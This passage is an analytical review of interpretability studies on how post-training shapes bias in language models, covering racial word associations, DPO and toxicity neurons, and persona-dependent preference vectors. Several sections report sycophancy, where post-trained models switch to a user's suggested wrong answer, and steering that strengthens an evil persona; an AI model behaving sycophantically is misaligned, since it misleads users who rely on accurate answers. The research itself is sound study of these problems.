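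The researchers also looked for the preferences in Llama-2-7B's activations without reducing its refusals. They fed the model questions paired with answers it later favoured and with answers it did not, and the activations formed separate clusters. This would be strong support if the clusters reflected preference, but they may just reflect vocabulary, since favoured and unfavoured answers name different groups. The longer version of the paper, *Silenced Biases* (2025), reports that the separation was greatest in the first layer, which fits the vocabulary explanation better because a model has done little more than look up the words at that point.

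The benchmark shows that a refusal is poor evidence of neutrality. Qwen-14B declined 87 per cent of questions, and a test that scores those refusals as fair wrongly counts missing answers as equal treatment. The results provide less evidence about whether the same model would treat users differently once it learned their nationality, which is the harm that Himelstein and colleagues have in mind.

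### Stereotypes that return and biases that begin with post-training

Evidence from outputs alone fits the hiding view in one respect. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) argues that safety training suppresses stereotypes mainly on tasks that look like bias tests. The study scores models on several formats, with higher scores for more stereotyped choices. On sentence completion, refusals dropped to 9.7 per cent and the stereotype score stayed at 0.815. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.156 on question answering, the most counter-stereotyped result in the study. Grok-4.1, which seldom refused, averaged above 0.82.

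This unevenness across formats would be expected if post-training had taught the models to handle a recognisable kind of question. The comparison between Claude and Grok is weaker evidence, because the two differ in much more than their safety training. A score as low as 0.156 also suggests that training did more than hide a stereotype, since hiding it would not make a model choose against it so often. The study measured no activations, so it can't show that the association behind the completed sentences is the same one that is missing from the answers.

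Other biases do not seem to be left over from pretraining. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examined the tendency of models to change an answer because of a cue in the prompt, such as a hint about which option the user favours. Instruction-tuned models did this, and changing their activations along a single direction affected how much they did it. Base models almost never followed the cues. Because they could have encoded the bias without acting on it, the researchers also checked their activations, which held only a faint trace of the same directions. Cue-following differs from racial or gender stereotyping, and some of the evidence comes from a single line of models, but post-training seems to have built most of the representation that drives this bias.

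## The view that post-training changes what a model represents

According to this view, post-training changes a model's representations and can strengthen or create biases in the process. The hiding view, by contrast, is that post-training leaves the associations from pretraining mostly intact. If the representations do change, researchers who look only for biases left over from the base model would miss some of a chat model's biases. A single change could also make a model fairer on one kind of question and less fair on another.

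### Matched prompts about race

The main evidence on social bias comes from Sun and colleagues, who compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3. They wrote 9,232 prompts in matched pairs, each with an implicit and an explicit prompt. An implicit prompt gave the model two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and told it to write "black" after one and "white" after the other. The matching explicit prompt asked whether the model agreed that one of "black" and "white" was more related to the grenade and the other to the walkman. The two prompts were alike in length, wording and word order, so they differed mainly in whether the model had to make an association or judge one. The prompts covered stereotypes that link Black people with weapons, guilt and unpleasant words such as "horrible".

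A model's score is the share of its answers that link "black" with the bad word. On explicit prompts the ideal score is 0, because a model can reject every such statement. On implicit prompts it has to use "black" once and "white" once, so only two answers are possible, one of which links "black" with the bad word. A model with no association would give that answer half the time, so the unbiased score is 50 per cent. A score of 0 would mean that the model always linked "white" with the bad word.

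This baseline assumes that word order favours neither answer. Sun and colleagues randomised the order, but their four sample versions of the walkman and grenade prompt are not balanced. A model that matched the words in the order given would link "black" with the grenade in three of the four.

In Llama 3 70B, explicit bias fell from 49.6 per cent in the base model to 8.1 per cent after post-training, while implicit bias rose from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent. An unbiased model would score 50 per cent on the implicit measure, so the excess nearly tripled, from 14.1 to 41.4 points. If post-training had only taught the model to decline or to phrase things neutrally, the implicit score should not have changed.

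Two variations on the implicit prompts suggest that this happens because the post-trained model seems to treat "black" and "white" as colours unless something in the prompt points to race. When the prompt began by telling the model to consider black and white purely as colours, the score was 93.6 per cent, almost the same as without the instruction. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the two words, it fell to 38.5 per cent. The score for names also differs from the neutral 50 per cent, because the model linked the white names with the bad words more often.

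English has many phrases in which black is bad and white is good, and a model that pairs the colour black with "horrible" may be repeating them. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever it could plausibly be taken as racial, whatever the speaker meant. That standard is reasonable for judging harm to a reader, but it doesn't establish whether the model has associated anything with Black people.

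The rise from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent may also have happened because post-training made the model better at the word task, so that an association it already had came out more consistently. Base models follow instructions poorly, and this one's explicit score of 49.6 per cent is about chance level. Sun and colleagues always took the model's most likely answer, so the score measures how often the model favoured "black", not how strongly. A slight preference would therefore raise the score a good deal if it became more consistent.

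### Whether "black" means a race or a colour

To see how the model represents the two words, Sun and colleagues applied the patching test described earlier to Llama 3 8B. As the placeholder for the masked word they chose "something", because it made the answers "race" and "color" almost equally likely to begin with. They took the activation of "black" or "white" from each layer in turn, inserted it at layer 2, and averaged the resulting changes in probability:

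ΔP(race) = average over layers of [P(race) with the patch − P(race) without it]

The race-blind score compares this with the same quantity for colour:

race-blind score = ΔP(colour) − ΔP(race)

If patching raises the average probability of "color" by 0.10 and lowers that of "race" by 0.09, the score is 0.19. A positive score means that the activation reads more as a colour than as a race, and a negative score means the reverse.

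| Model and type of prompt | "Black" and "white" | "Black" and "white", introduced as colours | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, implicit | −0.022 | −0.022 | −0.038 |
| Base, explicit | −0.051 | −0.030 | −0.042 |
| Post-trained, implicit | 0.188 | 0.189 | −0.345 |
| Post-trained, explicit | 0.005 | 0.096 | −0.334 |

For the post-trained model, the implicit prompts score the same whether or not they introduce the words as colours, and the scores in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.94 across layers. The model can represent race, as the names show, but it does not seem to do so for an ambiguous "black". This fits the larger model's behaviour well.

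The comparison with the base model is weaker. Sun and colleagues interpret its scores near zero as awareness of both meanings. But the base model also scores near zero (−0.038) for the names, and a name like "DeShawn" doesn't refer to a colour. A sensitive test should have given the names a strongly negative score, as this one did for the post-trained model. The base model may be bad at answering the question about the placeholder, in which case its scores are poor evidence of how it interprets "black". Patching the base model's activations into the post-trained model would help to distinguish this explanation from awareness of both meanings, although activations may not mean the same thing in both models.

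Sun and colleagues also used SelfIE, a method that inserts an activation into a prompt asking the model to describe it. On implicit prompts, the post-trained model gave about 74 per cent fewer descriptions related to race than the base model. This supports their account without relying on a forced choice between two answers. However, such descriptions also fell by 60 per cent on explicit prompts, where post-training had made the 70B model much fairer, so representing race less often does not always go with more bias.

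They propose that post-training taught the model to avoid racial bias, but that this training takes effect only when the model represents race. An ambiguous "black" that the model represents as a colour would not trigger it. They did not look for the part of the network that responds to race and suppresses the bias, so this link remains a hypothesis.

This view is harder to test because the evidence comes from models of different sizes. The 70B model looks fair on explicit prompts and biased on implicit ones, but the patching results come from the 8B model. The 8B model's explicit bias was still 61.1 per cent after post-training, so it hardly shows the discrepancy that the mechanism is supposed to explain.

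### Restoring the racial meaning

If the model is biased because it overlooks race, making it represent race should reduce the bias. Sun and colleagues recorded the activations of "black" and "white" in the phrase "Race: black and white". They then used them to replace the original activations, in blocks of ten neighbouring layers, while the post-trained 8B model did the implicit task. Implicit bias fell from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent.

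The drop of 26.1 points has to be compared with the 47.3 points by which the model originally exceeded the unbiased level:

(97.3 − 71.2) / (97.3 − 50) = 26.1 / 47.3 = 0.55

The injection thus removed a little over half of the excess, leaving 21.2 points. The paper's introduction gives a similar figure for the injected activations, a reduction of 54.9 per cent, but that number comes from a different experiment, in which fine-tuning lowered the score by 54.9 percentage points.

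Injection worked best in early layers and did little after layer 18, which makes sense if early layers determine a word's meaning and later layers build on it. Injecting into layers 5 to 14 lowered the score from 100 to 75 per cent for unpleasant words, from 100 to 82.5 for guilt and from 90 to 70 for weapons. Those results average about 76 per cent, so the reported 71.2 seems to combine the best block of layers for each stereotype, including one that lowered the weapons score to 57.5. Each score is based on 40 prompts, and choosing the best block after seeing the results makes the method look more effective than it is.

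Sun and colleagues report no run in which they injected activations from an unrelated phrase. Any foreign activation might disturb the word task and push the answers towards 50 per cent. Injecting into the later layers had little effect, which is evidence against a general disturbance, but a swap early in the network could disrupt the model more than a late one. Injecting activations for the same two words, taken from a sentence about paint, would have been a useful control.

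In the fine-tuning experiment, the researchers trained the 8B model on 431 examples that paired an ambiguous use of "black" or "white" with a reply about race. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and adds small trainable matrices to a model's existing weights. Implicit bias fell from 97.3 to 42.4 per cent, below the unbiased level. Training only the early layers reduced it to 42.3 per cent, and training only the later layers reduced it to 58.7 per cent.

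Explicit bias fell too, from 61.1 to 11.5 per cent with early-layer training. On BBQ, the bias benchmark used in the refusal experiments described earlier, the share of biased answers dropped from 46.5 to 26.4 per cent. After training of the late layers or all layers, the model failed to give a clear answer about 17 per cent of the time, compared with 3.7 per cent after early-layer training and 0.7 per cent before training.

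These effects are large, but the training examples taught more than the meaning of a word. One reply included the explanation that White and Black employees often experience workplace policies differently because of "disparities in enforcement and corporate bias". A model trained on hundreds of such replies learns that discrimination is the relevant topic, and could become less biased for that reason. The injection experiment tests the proposed mechanism more cleanly, and its effect is smaller.

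The study covers only one model family and two words with an unusual double meaning. "Woman" and "Muslim" have no harmless second meaning that a model could use instead. Sun and colleagues suggest studying gender next, but the mechanism would have to be different there.

### Cues that most base models ignore

A bias that appears only after post-training is better evidence that post-training can create a bias. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), whose main result the previous section described, tested seven cues that might bias a model's answer, using five families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One cue, a user's remark that the answer is probably C, tests for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user. Others include an irrelevant fact, a misleading argument, worked examples with wrong answers, and a fabricated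 earlier turn in which the model has already chosen C.

The researchers asked each multiple-choice question with and without the cue. A pair counts as flipped if the model was right without the cue and gave the suggested wrong answer with it. It counts as resisted if the model was right both times. The researchers compare the number of flips, and four of the five base models had less than 4 per cent as many flips as their post-trained versions. That comparison overstates the gap, because the base models produced far fewer usable pairs. The table instead gives flips as a percentage of all flipped and resisted pairs, calculated from the paper's counts.

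| Model family | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 46.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.6 | 31.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.6 | 49.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7.6 | 64.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.4 | 23.6 |

The gap remains very large in four families. It is reversed in Qwen, whose base model follows cues more than twice as often as its post-trained model. Qwen's developers used earlier post-trained models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, so the base model may have learned to follow cues from those models. The researchers mention this possibility but could not test it. Some of the other base models' resistance to cues may come from the test format, since they rarely gave a readable answer letter when the prompt contained a misleading argument.

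The hiding view predicts that the base models encode the bias anyway. These models flipped too rarely to provide examples of it, so the researchers used labels from the post-trained models. They gave a base model the same prompts and tested whether its activations could separate the prompts on which its post-trained version had flipped from the ones on which that version had resisted. To control for question difficulty, they repeated the test on the prompts without cues.

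They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen resisted one, so chance is 0.5. The results below are averages over the four families other than Qwen.

| Cue | Post-trained model | Base model | Base model, cue removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Five other cues, average | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

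For the five other cues, the base model does barely better with the cue than without it. It does clearly better with a user's suggestion, so the bias that best fits the name sycophancy has a precursor in the base model. But the base and post-trained directions are very different, with an average cosine of only 0.04 to 0.10 in these four families (identical directions would have a cosine of 1).

The flipped and resisted prompts both contain the cue, so this probe would find nothing if a base model registered the user's preference for C equally well in all of them. The result therefore shows that base models carry little information about when a post-trained model will give in, but they may still represent the cue itself.

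OLMo 2's developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training, so the researchers could see when the change happened. Most of it happened during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. During this stage, the flip rate among all questions that the model could answer without a cue rose from 5.3 to 57.7 per cent. By the end of the stage, the direction already had a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the finished model's direction. The later preference training added little. The susceptibility may therefore be a side effect of learning to use whatever the user provides, and have little to do with training on human approval. However, the evidence comes from one series of checkpoints, and other developers order and mix their training differently.

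Steering confirmed that the directions affect whether a model gives in. The researchers subtracted each direction at a strength that kept at least 90 per cent of the resisted answers correct. This restored the right answer in 7 to 20 per cent of flipped cases, compared with less than 5 per cent for a random direction. Most flipped answers stayed wrong, so a single direction captures only part of what makes a model give in. All these results come from models that answered with one letter. In a pilot with written reasoning, the direction was much weaker and largely unrelated to the original one.

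### Where preference training acts

Neither of these studies explains how training changes the computation. An early attempt came from Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, who trained GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to produce less toxic text. They used direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which learns from pairs of continuations, one preferred and one rejected. It minimises

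loss = −log σ(β[log(P(preferred) / P₀(preferred)) − log(P(rejected) / P₀(rejected))]),

where P is the probability that the model in training assigns to a continuation, P₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the original, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. At the start the two models agree, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred continuation and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes 1.39, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.63.

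Lee and colleagues looked for toxicity in the model's MLP blocks, the part of each layer that processes one token at a time. An MLP block adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the residual stream x:

update = Σ mᵢvᵢ, with mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

Here σ, unlike the σ in the loss, keeps positive inputs and reduces negative ones to nearly zero. Each neuron i has a vector kᵢ that determines when it becomes active and a vector vᵢ that it adds when active. The researchers trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and found neurons whose vᵢ pointed in the same direction as the probe's vector. Many of these vᵢ made swear words more likely.

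DPO reduced the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, but the weights hardly changed, and the toxic vectors were almost identical before and after. The input to the toxic neurons changed instead. For example, if kᵢ · x was 0.3 before training and small changes in earlier layers lower it to −0.1, the neuron then adds almost nothing, even though its own vector is the same. Lee and colleagues could restore the toxic behaviour by reactivating the toxic vectors. They concluded that DPO bypasses the ability to write toxic text without removing it, which gave the hiding view a concrete mechanism.

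Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later revised this mechanism in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, after repeating the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three newer models. They set only the toxic neurons to their average activation after DPO and measured how much of the drop in toxicity this reproduced. For the 256 neurons best aligned with the toxicity probe, it was 24 per cent in GPT-2, 17 per cent in Mistral-7B, 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5 per cent in Gemma-2-2B. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Roughly half of the neurons moved towards the toxic direction and half away from it, with a small net reduction. So the toxic vectors remain after DPO, as Lee and colleagues found, but their reduced activation accounts for little of the drop in toxicity, especially in the newer models.

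*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) argues that the change occurs in a much smaller part of the model. Chaudhury compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.2-1B on 80 pairs of responses that people had ranked for helpfulness and harmlessness. For each pair, he measured how much more probable the model made the preferred response than the rejected one. He then replaced the base model's activations with the post-trained model's, one layer at a time. This increased the difference most in the middle of the network, around layer 8 of 16, and four components of the activations reproduced nearly all of the increase.

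The claim that alignment sits in a narrow middle band of layers needs better support. When Chaudhury reversed the patching and put base activations into the post-trained model, its preferences changed little. If a middle layer were the bottleneck, base activations there should have removed the effect of post-training. Later layers of the post-trained model can apparently restore it. In his regression, layer 8 was the only layer whose activations predicted the gain, but the coefficient was negative, so larger changes at that layer went with smaller gains. The paper is also inconsistent about basic facts. It describes the tuning as supervised fine-tuning in some places and as DPO in others, and it gives the share of variance in the four components as both about 15 per cent and 98.6 per cent.

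The different answers about location may both be right, since one concerns the neurons that reduce toxicity and the other concerns the layers that carry a general preference for better responses. But they are a reason not to treat post-training as a single method. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) applied six preference-training methods to three small models and trained probes to tell which of two responses a dataset marked as better. PPO and GRPO reinforce the model's own highly rated responses. DPO, SimPO and ORPO learn from pairs of responses, and KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad. The table gives the probe's accuracy at the best layer, in per cent.

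| Method | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 76.6 | 84.4 | 89.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 84.7 | 89.0 |
| SimPO | 76.6 | 84.6 | 89.1 |
| DPO | 76.7 | 80.3 | 84.7 |
| ORPO | 76.9 | 78.6 | 85.4 |
| GRPO | 81.8 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| KTO | 92.2 | 95.8 | 97.0 |

DPO made preferences harder to decode in Llama and Qwen, while KTO and GRPO made them easier to decode in every model. These changes are a poor guide to whether a model's answers have improved. Llama's score on a standard conversation benchmark rose slightly after DPO, from 6.33 to 6.45 out of 10, and was 6.31 after KTO. ORPO damaged Llama so badly that its score fell to 2.12, and that damage may be enough to explain its low probe accuracy.

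Sinha and colleagues attribute the differences to the training objectives, but the comparison does not isolate them. The learning rate for ORPO was ten times that for DPO. The methods also used different versions of the dataset: DPO and SimPO shared one, PPO and GRPO shared another, and KTO had its own. The researchers drew each method's test pairs from its own version, so the pairs for KTO's probe may have been easier. All three models had already gone through post-training, so the results concern a second round of it. The researchers acknowledge that they made no causal interventions. Their results concern general response quality, and a method's effect on racial or gender associations could differ considerably.

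### Which findings conflict with the hiding view

Cue-following conflicts most clearly with the idea that post-training only hides existing behaviour, because the base models in four model families showed little of it. The income gap that Fuentes and Mueller found in the reading level of answers also appeared only after tuning. Auditors who assume that every bias comes from the pretraining text would misidentify the cause of both.

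The racial word associations are harder to classify. Post-training seems to have changed how the model reads "black", even on prompts that involved no refusal. This goes against the idea that post-training mainly teaches a model when to decline and how to sound neutral. But the link between "black" and bad things could well come from pretraining, since the base model already leaned that way. Sun and colleagues leave the origin of that link to future work. Their results are consistent with post-training changing the meaning the model gives the word, which then allows an existing association to appear.

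The toxicity results are compatible with the hiding view, which predicts that weights barely move and toxic vectors survive. The finding that the change is spread over many neurons is also compatible with it. The refused-knowledge study by Shrivastava and Holtzman counts against any claim that post-training rewrites representations wholesale, because probes from the base models often worked on the chat models without adjustment. Training can still change how a model interprets an ambiguous word while preserving what it encodes about occupations.

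The two views imply different remedies. If a bias is a leftover, the natural remedy is to erase the association or the concept behind it. If the model is biased because it fails to represent race, erasing race from its activations could make the bias worse, and developers should strengthen the concept instead. Sun and colleagues got their improvements by adding information about race, but they did not compare this with erasing it from the same model on the same prompts.

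## The view that preferences are represented but depend on the persona

According to the persona view, a language model's activations encode how favourable an option is, but the encoding changes with the character the model is playing. A short instruction can switch the model from its default persona, a helpful assistant, to a mathematician, a cynic or a villain, and these characters favour different things. If this is right, a probe would read the current character's values, and there might be no fixed set of values underlying all the characters. An audit of the default assistant could then reveal little about the same model in another role.

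### Fitting utilities to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) set out the method behind most of this work in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, including "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and showed them in pairs to 23 models. Each model had to answer "A" or "B" to indicate which state it would prefer. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answer counts to get a probability for each choice.

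A model may choose x over y on one run and y over x on the next. Mazeika and colleagues therefore fitted a random-utility model, in which an outcome's utility is a fresh draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ² each time the outcome comes up, and the higher draw wins:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. Suppose x has a mean of 1.0, y has a mean of 0.4 and both have a variance of 0.5. The difference between the means, 0.6, divided by √(0.5 + 0.5) is 0.6, so the model should choose x with probability Φ(0.6), or 73 per cent of the time. If both variances were 2, the same difference would give Φ(0.3), or 62 per cent. Fitting finds the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices. The method resembles the Bradley–Terry model, except that each option has its own variance.

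Any set of choices has a best-fitting utility function, so the researchers checked how orderly the choices were. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller models.

They then trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance of an outcome's utility from the activations for that outcome alone. In larger models, the best layer's probe accounted for the choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. The ranking can therefore be decoded from single outcomes, without a comparison in the prompt. However, a probe could do this by detecting an outcome's subject, such as money or illness, if the model ranks those subjects in a consistent order.

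Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. But one of their experiments shows that the same weights can produce many such systems, of which the default assistant's is one. To map political views, they had Llama 3.3 70B simulate more than 30 politicians and party averages, and fitted utilities for each over 150 policies. The map had a clear left-to-right axis, and the models' default utilities clustered closely together on it.

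Choices can also shift when the prompt doesn't ask the model to play a character. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no surrounding task. The models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes". The rankings differed significantly between two contexts in 37 per cent of 300 tests, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. Relative to their averages, all five models leaned further towards the Global South in the video script and further towards the Global North with no surrounding task.

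In a second experiment, on 50 outcomes, the broad order survived a change of context, but exchange rates moved a good deal. Mazeika and colleagues had derived such rates by fitting a curve to the utility of N lives in a country,

U(N) = a ln N + b,

and asking how many lives in one country have the same utility as one life in another. If two countries share the same a, the rate is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a). GPT-4o's rate of roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life then corresponds to a gap of 2.3a in utility. Trhlik and colleagues found that context changed rates by a factor of 2.47 at the median, which requires a shift of only 0.9a. Because the formula is exponential, moderate movements in utility become large movements in the rate. The ten-to-one figure looks more extreme than the preference behind it, and the factor of 2.47 makes preferences look less stable than they are.

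A utility fitted to a model's choices may have little influence on its other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Language models acting as blind judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time (interval 48.7 to 53.6). Stressing the importance of doing well produced the preferred piece 76.8 per cent of the time.

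On the persona view, a possible reason is that a conscientious assistant does its best work whoever benefits. But consequences still mattered somewhat, because work for a harmful cause beat work for no stated cause only 40.5 per cent of the time. The result is a reason not to read "preference" here as a goal that the model pursues.

### A preference vector in Gemma and Qwen

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) distinguish descriptive representations in a model's activations, such as one that marks ice cream as cold, from evaluative ones, such as one that marks it as good. They call a direction evaluative if pushing activations along it changes the model's choices, if the same object's position along it changes when the model's preferences change, and if it has the same meaning for options with little else in common.

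The researchers used 6,000 tasks from five public collections, including ordinary user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They gave two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, two tasks at a time and required them to choose one to complete. These choices are revealed preferences in a stricter sense than answers about hypothetical states of the world. After fitting a utility to every task, the researchers gave the model each task alone and recorded the activation at the token that ends the user's turn. They trained a linear probe on 5,000 tasks to predict the utility from this activation and tested it on the other 1,000.

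The predictions correlated with the held-out utilities at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen. A probe could achieve this by learning which topics the model prefers, such as mathematics over fraud, so the researchers also left one of 14 topics out of training at a time and tested the probe on it. The correlations fell only to 0.834 and 0.872. The researchers also fitted a probe to vectors from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a text encoder that encodes a text's content but plays no part in the choices. The probes on the models' own activations predicted the utilities better, and their advantage was larger on topics left out of training.

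An earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, included Gemma's base model in the same comparison. On topics left out of the probes' training, a probe on the chat model's activations reached 0.82, one on the base model's activations 0.63 and one on a small text encoder 0.35. Post-training raised the score most on harmful requests, security, mathematics and coding. All the utilities came from the chat model, so the 0.63 isn't evidence that the base model prefers anything. Pretraining may teach a model to represent what the character it is writing would value, or it may only produce descriptive features that happen to predict the chat model's choices.

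A better test is to change the preference while keeping the task fixed. Gilg and colleagues added instructions such as "you adore cheese" and compared the change in the probe's score with the change in the model's choices. On tasks about the named subject, the two changes correlated at about 0.95. When the subject appeared in a different kind of task, such as a mathematics problem about cheese, the correlation was still 0.86.

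They also gave the models ten-sentence biographies in which only one sentence differed, expressing either fascination or boredom with a subject. Out of 50 tasks, the one on that subject showed the largest rise in score in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. A probe that registered only the task could not have produced this result. Mentioning a subject could also make matching tasks more prominent in the activations. Comparing fascination with boredom controls for this, since both sentences mention the subject equally, but it may not control for every effect of positive wording on a matching task.

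### The reversal under an evil persona

To test whether the vector tracks a whole character's preferences, the researchers wrote a prompt giving Gemma the persona of "Damien Kross", who takes pleasure in cruelty. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless rewrites on the same topics, supplied a response that fulfilled each request, and read the probe at the end of the response. On average, the probe scored the harmful requests 4.52 lower than the harmless ones when Gemma was the default Assistant, and 1.15 higher when it was Kross.

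On the same conversations, the text encoder's probe also scored the harmful member lower, by 3.23 without the persona and by 1.01 with it. Because this gap did not reverse, Gilg and colleagues argue that descriptive features cannot explain the reversal in Gemma. A persona called Aura, whose prompt gives it an inner life but no taste for harm, narrowed Gemma's gap without reversing it. The reversal is therefore unlikely to be a disruption that any persona prompt would cause.

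The encoder's result is less clear-cut than the difference in sign suggests, because its gap shrank by 69 per cent, while Gemma's moved by 125 per cent of its original size. A system that only summarises text can therefore produce much of the change, and Gemma's activations add the rest, which takes the score past zero. In another test, an instruction to lie reversed the encoder's scores for true and false statements, as it did Gemma's. The reversal on harm also appeared only in Gemma at the end of the response. At the end of the user's request, and at both positions in Qwen, the gap narrowed but did not change sign.

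### Steering, patching and removal

To test for a causal effect, the researchers added the vector to the activations of one task's words and subtracted it from those of the other, at layer 23 of Gemma's 62. As they raised the strength from −6 to +6 per cent of the average activation's length, the probability of choosing the first task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. The vector had a similar effect on pairs of one harmful and one harmless task, and a random direction of the same size had none. The researchers extended the range to 6 per cent after looking at results from these pairs, so the results at the end points are exploratory.

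The earlier report found a shift of only about 17 percentage points, even though it used pairs on which the model was already undecided. The choice of layer may explain much of the difference, because the earlier report used a probe from layer 31, while the later sweep found the strongest effects between layers 17 and 26.

Qwen gave a very different result. The pilot used only ten pairs, but making the steering up to 40 times stronger didn't help either. The table compares the two models with steering at 5 per cent strength. The row on true and false statements shows the gap between the average scores, measured in standard deviations.

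| Test | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with held-out utilities | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| Same, with the topic left out of training | 0.834 | 0.872 |
| Gap between true and false statements | 1.9 | 1.27 |
| Harm gap under the evil persona | Reverses after the response | Narrows |
| Change in choice probability from steering | 0.94 | 0.06 |

Qwen's probe is more accurate than the other model's but less effective for steering, so the evidence that the vector controls choices comes from only one model. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen may respond less to steering at a single layer because it sends each token through only some of its many sub-networks.

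Even in Gemma, the vector does not seem to be necessary. When the researchers erased it from every token, the model made the same choice in 98 to 99 per cent of pairs. When they erased a random direction, it made the same choice in 75 to 96 per cent. The random result is surprising for such a small intervention, and it suggests that Gemma's usual choices depend more on other directions. The researchers suggest that the computation is spread over enough directions for the model to work without one, and acknowledge that removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a test.

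To find where the model represents its choice, the researchers showed Gemma a pair of tasks and replaced the activation at the last token of the user's turn with the one from a prompt that listed the same tasks in the opposite order. Patching at all layers reversed 56.9 per cent of choices. At single layers, the effect was near zero up to layer 24, exceeded half from 28 to 34, and vanished at 35. The choice therefore seems to collect at this token in later layers than those where steering the tasks' words works best.

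Some of the information the patch carried was only about position. In a smaller follow-up, the patch reversed 84 per cent of choices when both prompts had the same tasks, and still reversed 31 per cent when the second prompt had unrelated tasks. The patch also replaced the whole activation, so the result does not show that the preference vector caused the reversals.

### Transfer between personas

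If personas share a way of representing preferences, a probe trained on one should predict another's choices. The researchers started with Aura and fifteen prompted characters and picked six whose preferences differed widely: Aura, a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian, a slacker and Kross. They added the Assistant, fitted utilities for each of the seven personas on Gemma, and tested each persona's probe on the other six, which gives 42 ordered pairs.

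A high correlation between the Assistant's probe and another persona's utilities would be weak evidence by itself, because personas can have similar tastes. It has to be compared with the correlation between the two personas' utilities. If the probe gave each task the Assistant's score whatever character the model was playing, the two correlations would be equal. For Kross, the correlation between utilities is −0.146, because he tends to favour what the Assistant avoids. But the probe's correlation with his utilities was +0.243 when it read activations recorded under his prompt. The tasks were the same, so the difference would have to come from what the prompt changed in the activations. In all 42 pairs of personas, the probe's correlation was higher than the correlation between utilities.

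The utility correlation is not a strict upper limit, however, because the probe's errors in copying the Assistant's utilities could happen to match another persona's preferences. With a correlation of 0.867 to the Assistant's utilities, a fixed score could in principle correlate with Kross's at up to 0.867 × (−0.146) + √(1 − 0.867²) × √(1 − 0.146²), or about 0.37. That would require the errors to match his preferences perfectly, and a similar coincidence across 42 pairs is unlikely. A stricter baseline would score each task from activations recorded without the persona prompt and compare those scores with the persona's utilities.

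The transfer is also weak in places. A correlation of 0.243 accounts for 6 per cent of the variation in Kross's utilities. In the earlier report, a probe for the default assistant correlated at −0.16 with his utilities, so this result seems to depend on details of the set-up. The probes' weight vectors have an average cosine of only 0.09 across personas, which rules out one identical direction. The personas could still share a representation, because different weights can produce similar predictions when the activations vary together.

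When a probe trained on one persona is applied to another, its predictions reflect a mixture of both personas' preferences, usually with more weight on the original's, rather than the active persona's alone. Across 30 pairs of personas that excluded the Assistant, the predictions correlated on average at 0.43 with the utilities of the persona being played and at 0.674 with those of the persona the probe was trained on.

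Gilg and colleagues also tested whether a fixed Assistant lay beneath the other personas. If it did, the part of the predictions that neither persona explained should have resembled the Assistant's utilities most. That part resembled the mathematician's utilities slightly more than the Assistant's, and it resembled Aura's and the strategist's about as much as the Assistant's. This counts against a fixed Assistant beneath every persona, but not against an underlying set of values that differs from those of all seven personas.

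Steering transferred between personas better than prediction did. The Assistant's vector moved the choices of all six other personas, with an average change in probability of 0.90 on Gemma. In open-ended writing, it strengthened whichever character was active. For example, it raised a judge's rating of Kross's evilness from 3.14 to 4.9, while the Assistant's rating stayed at about 1 at every steering strength.

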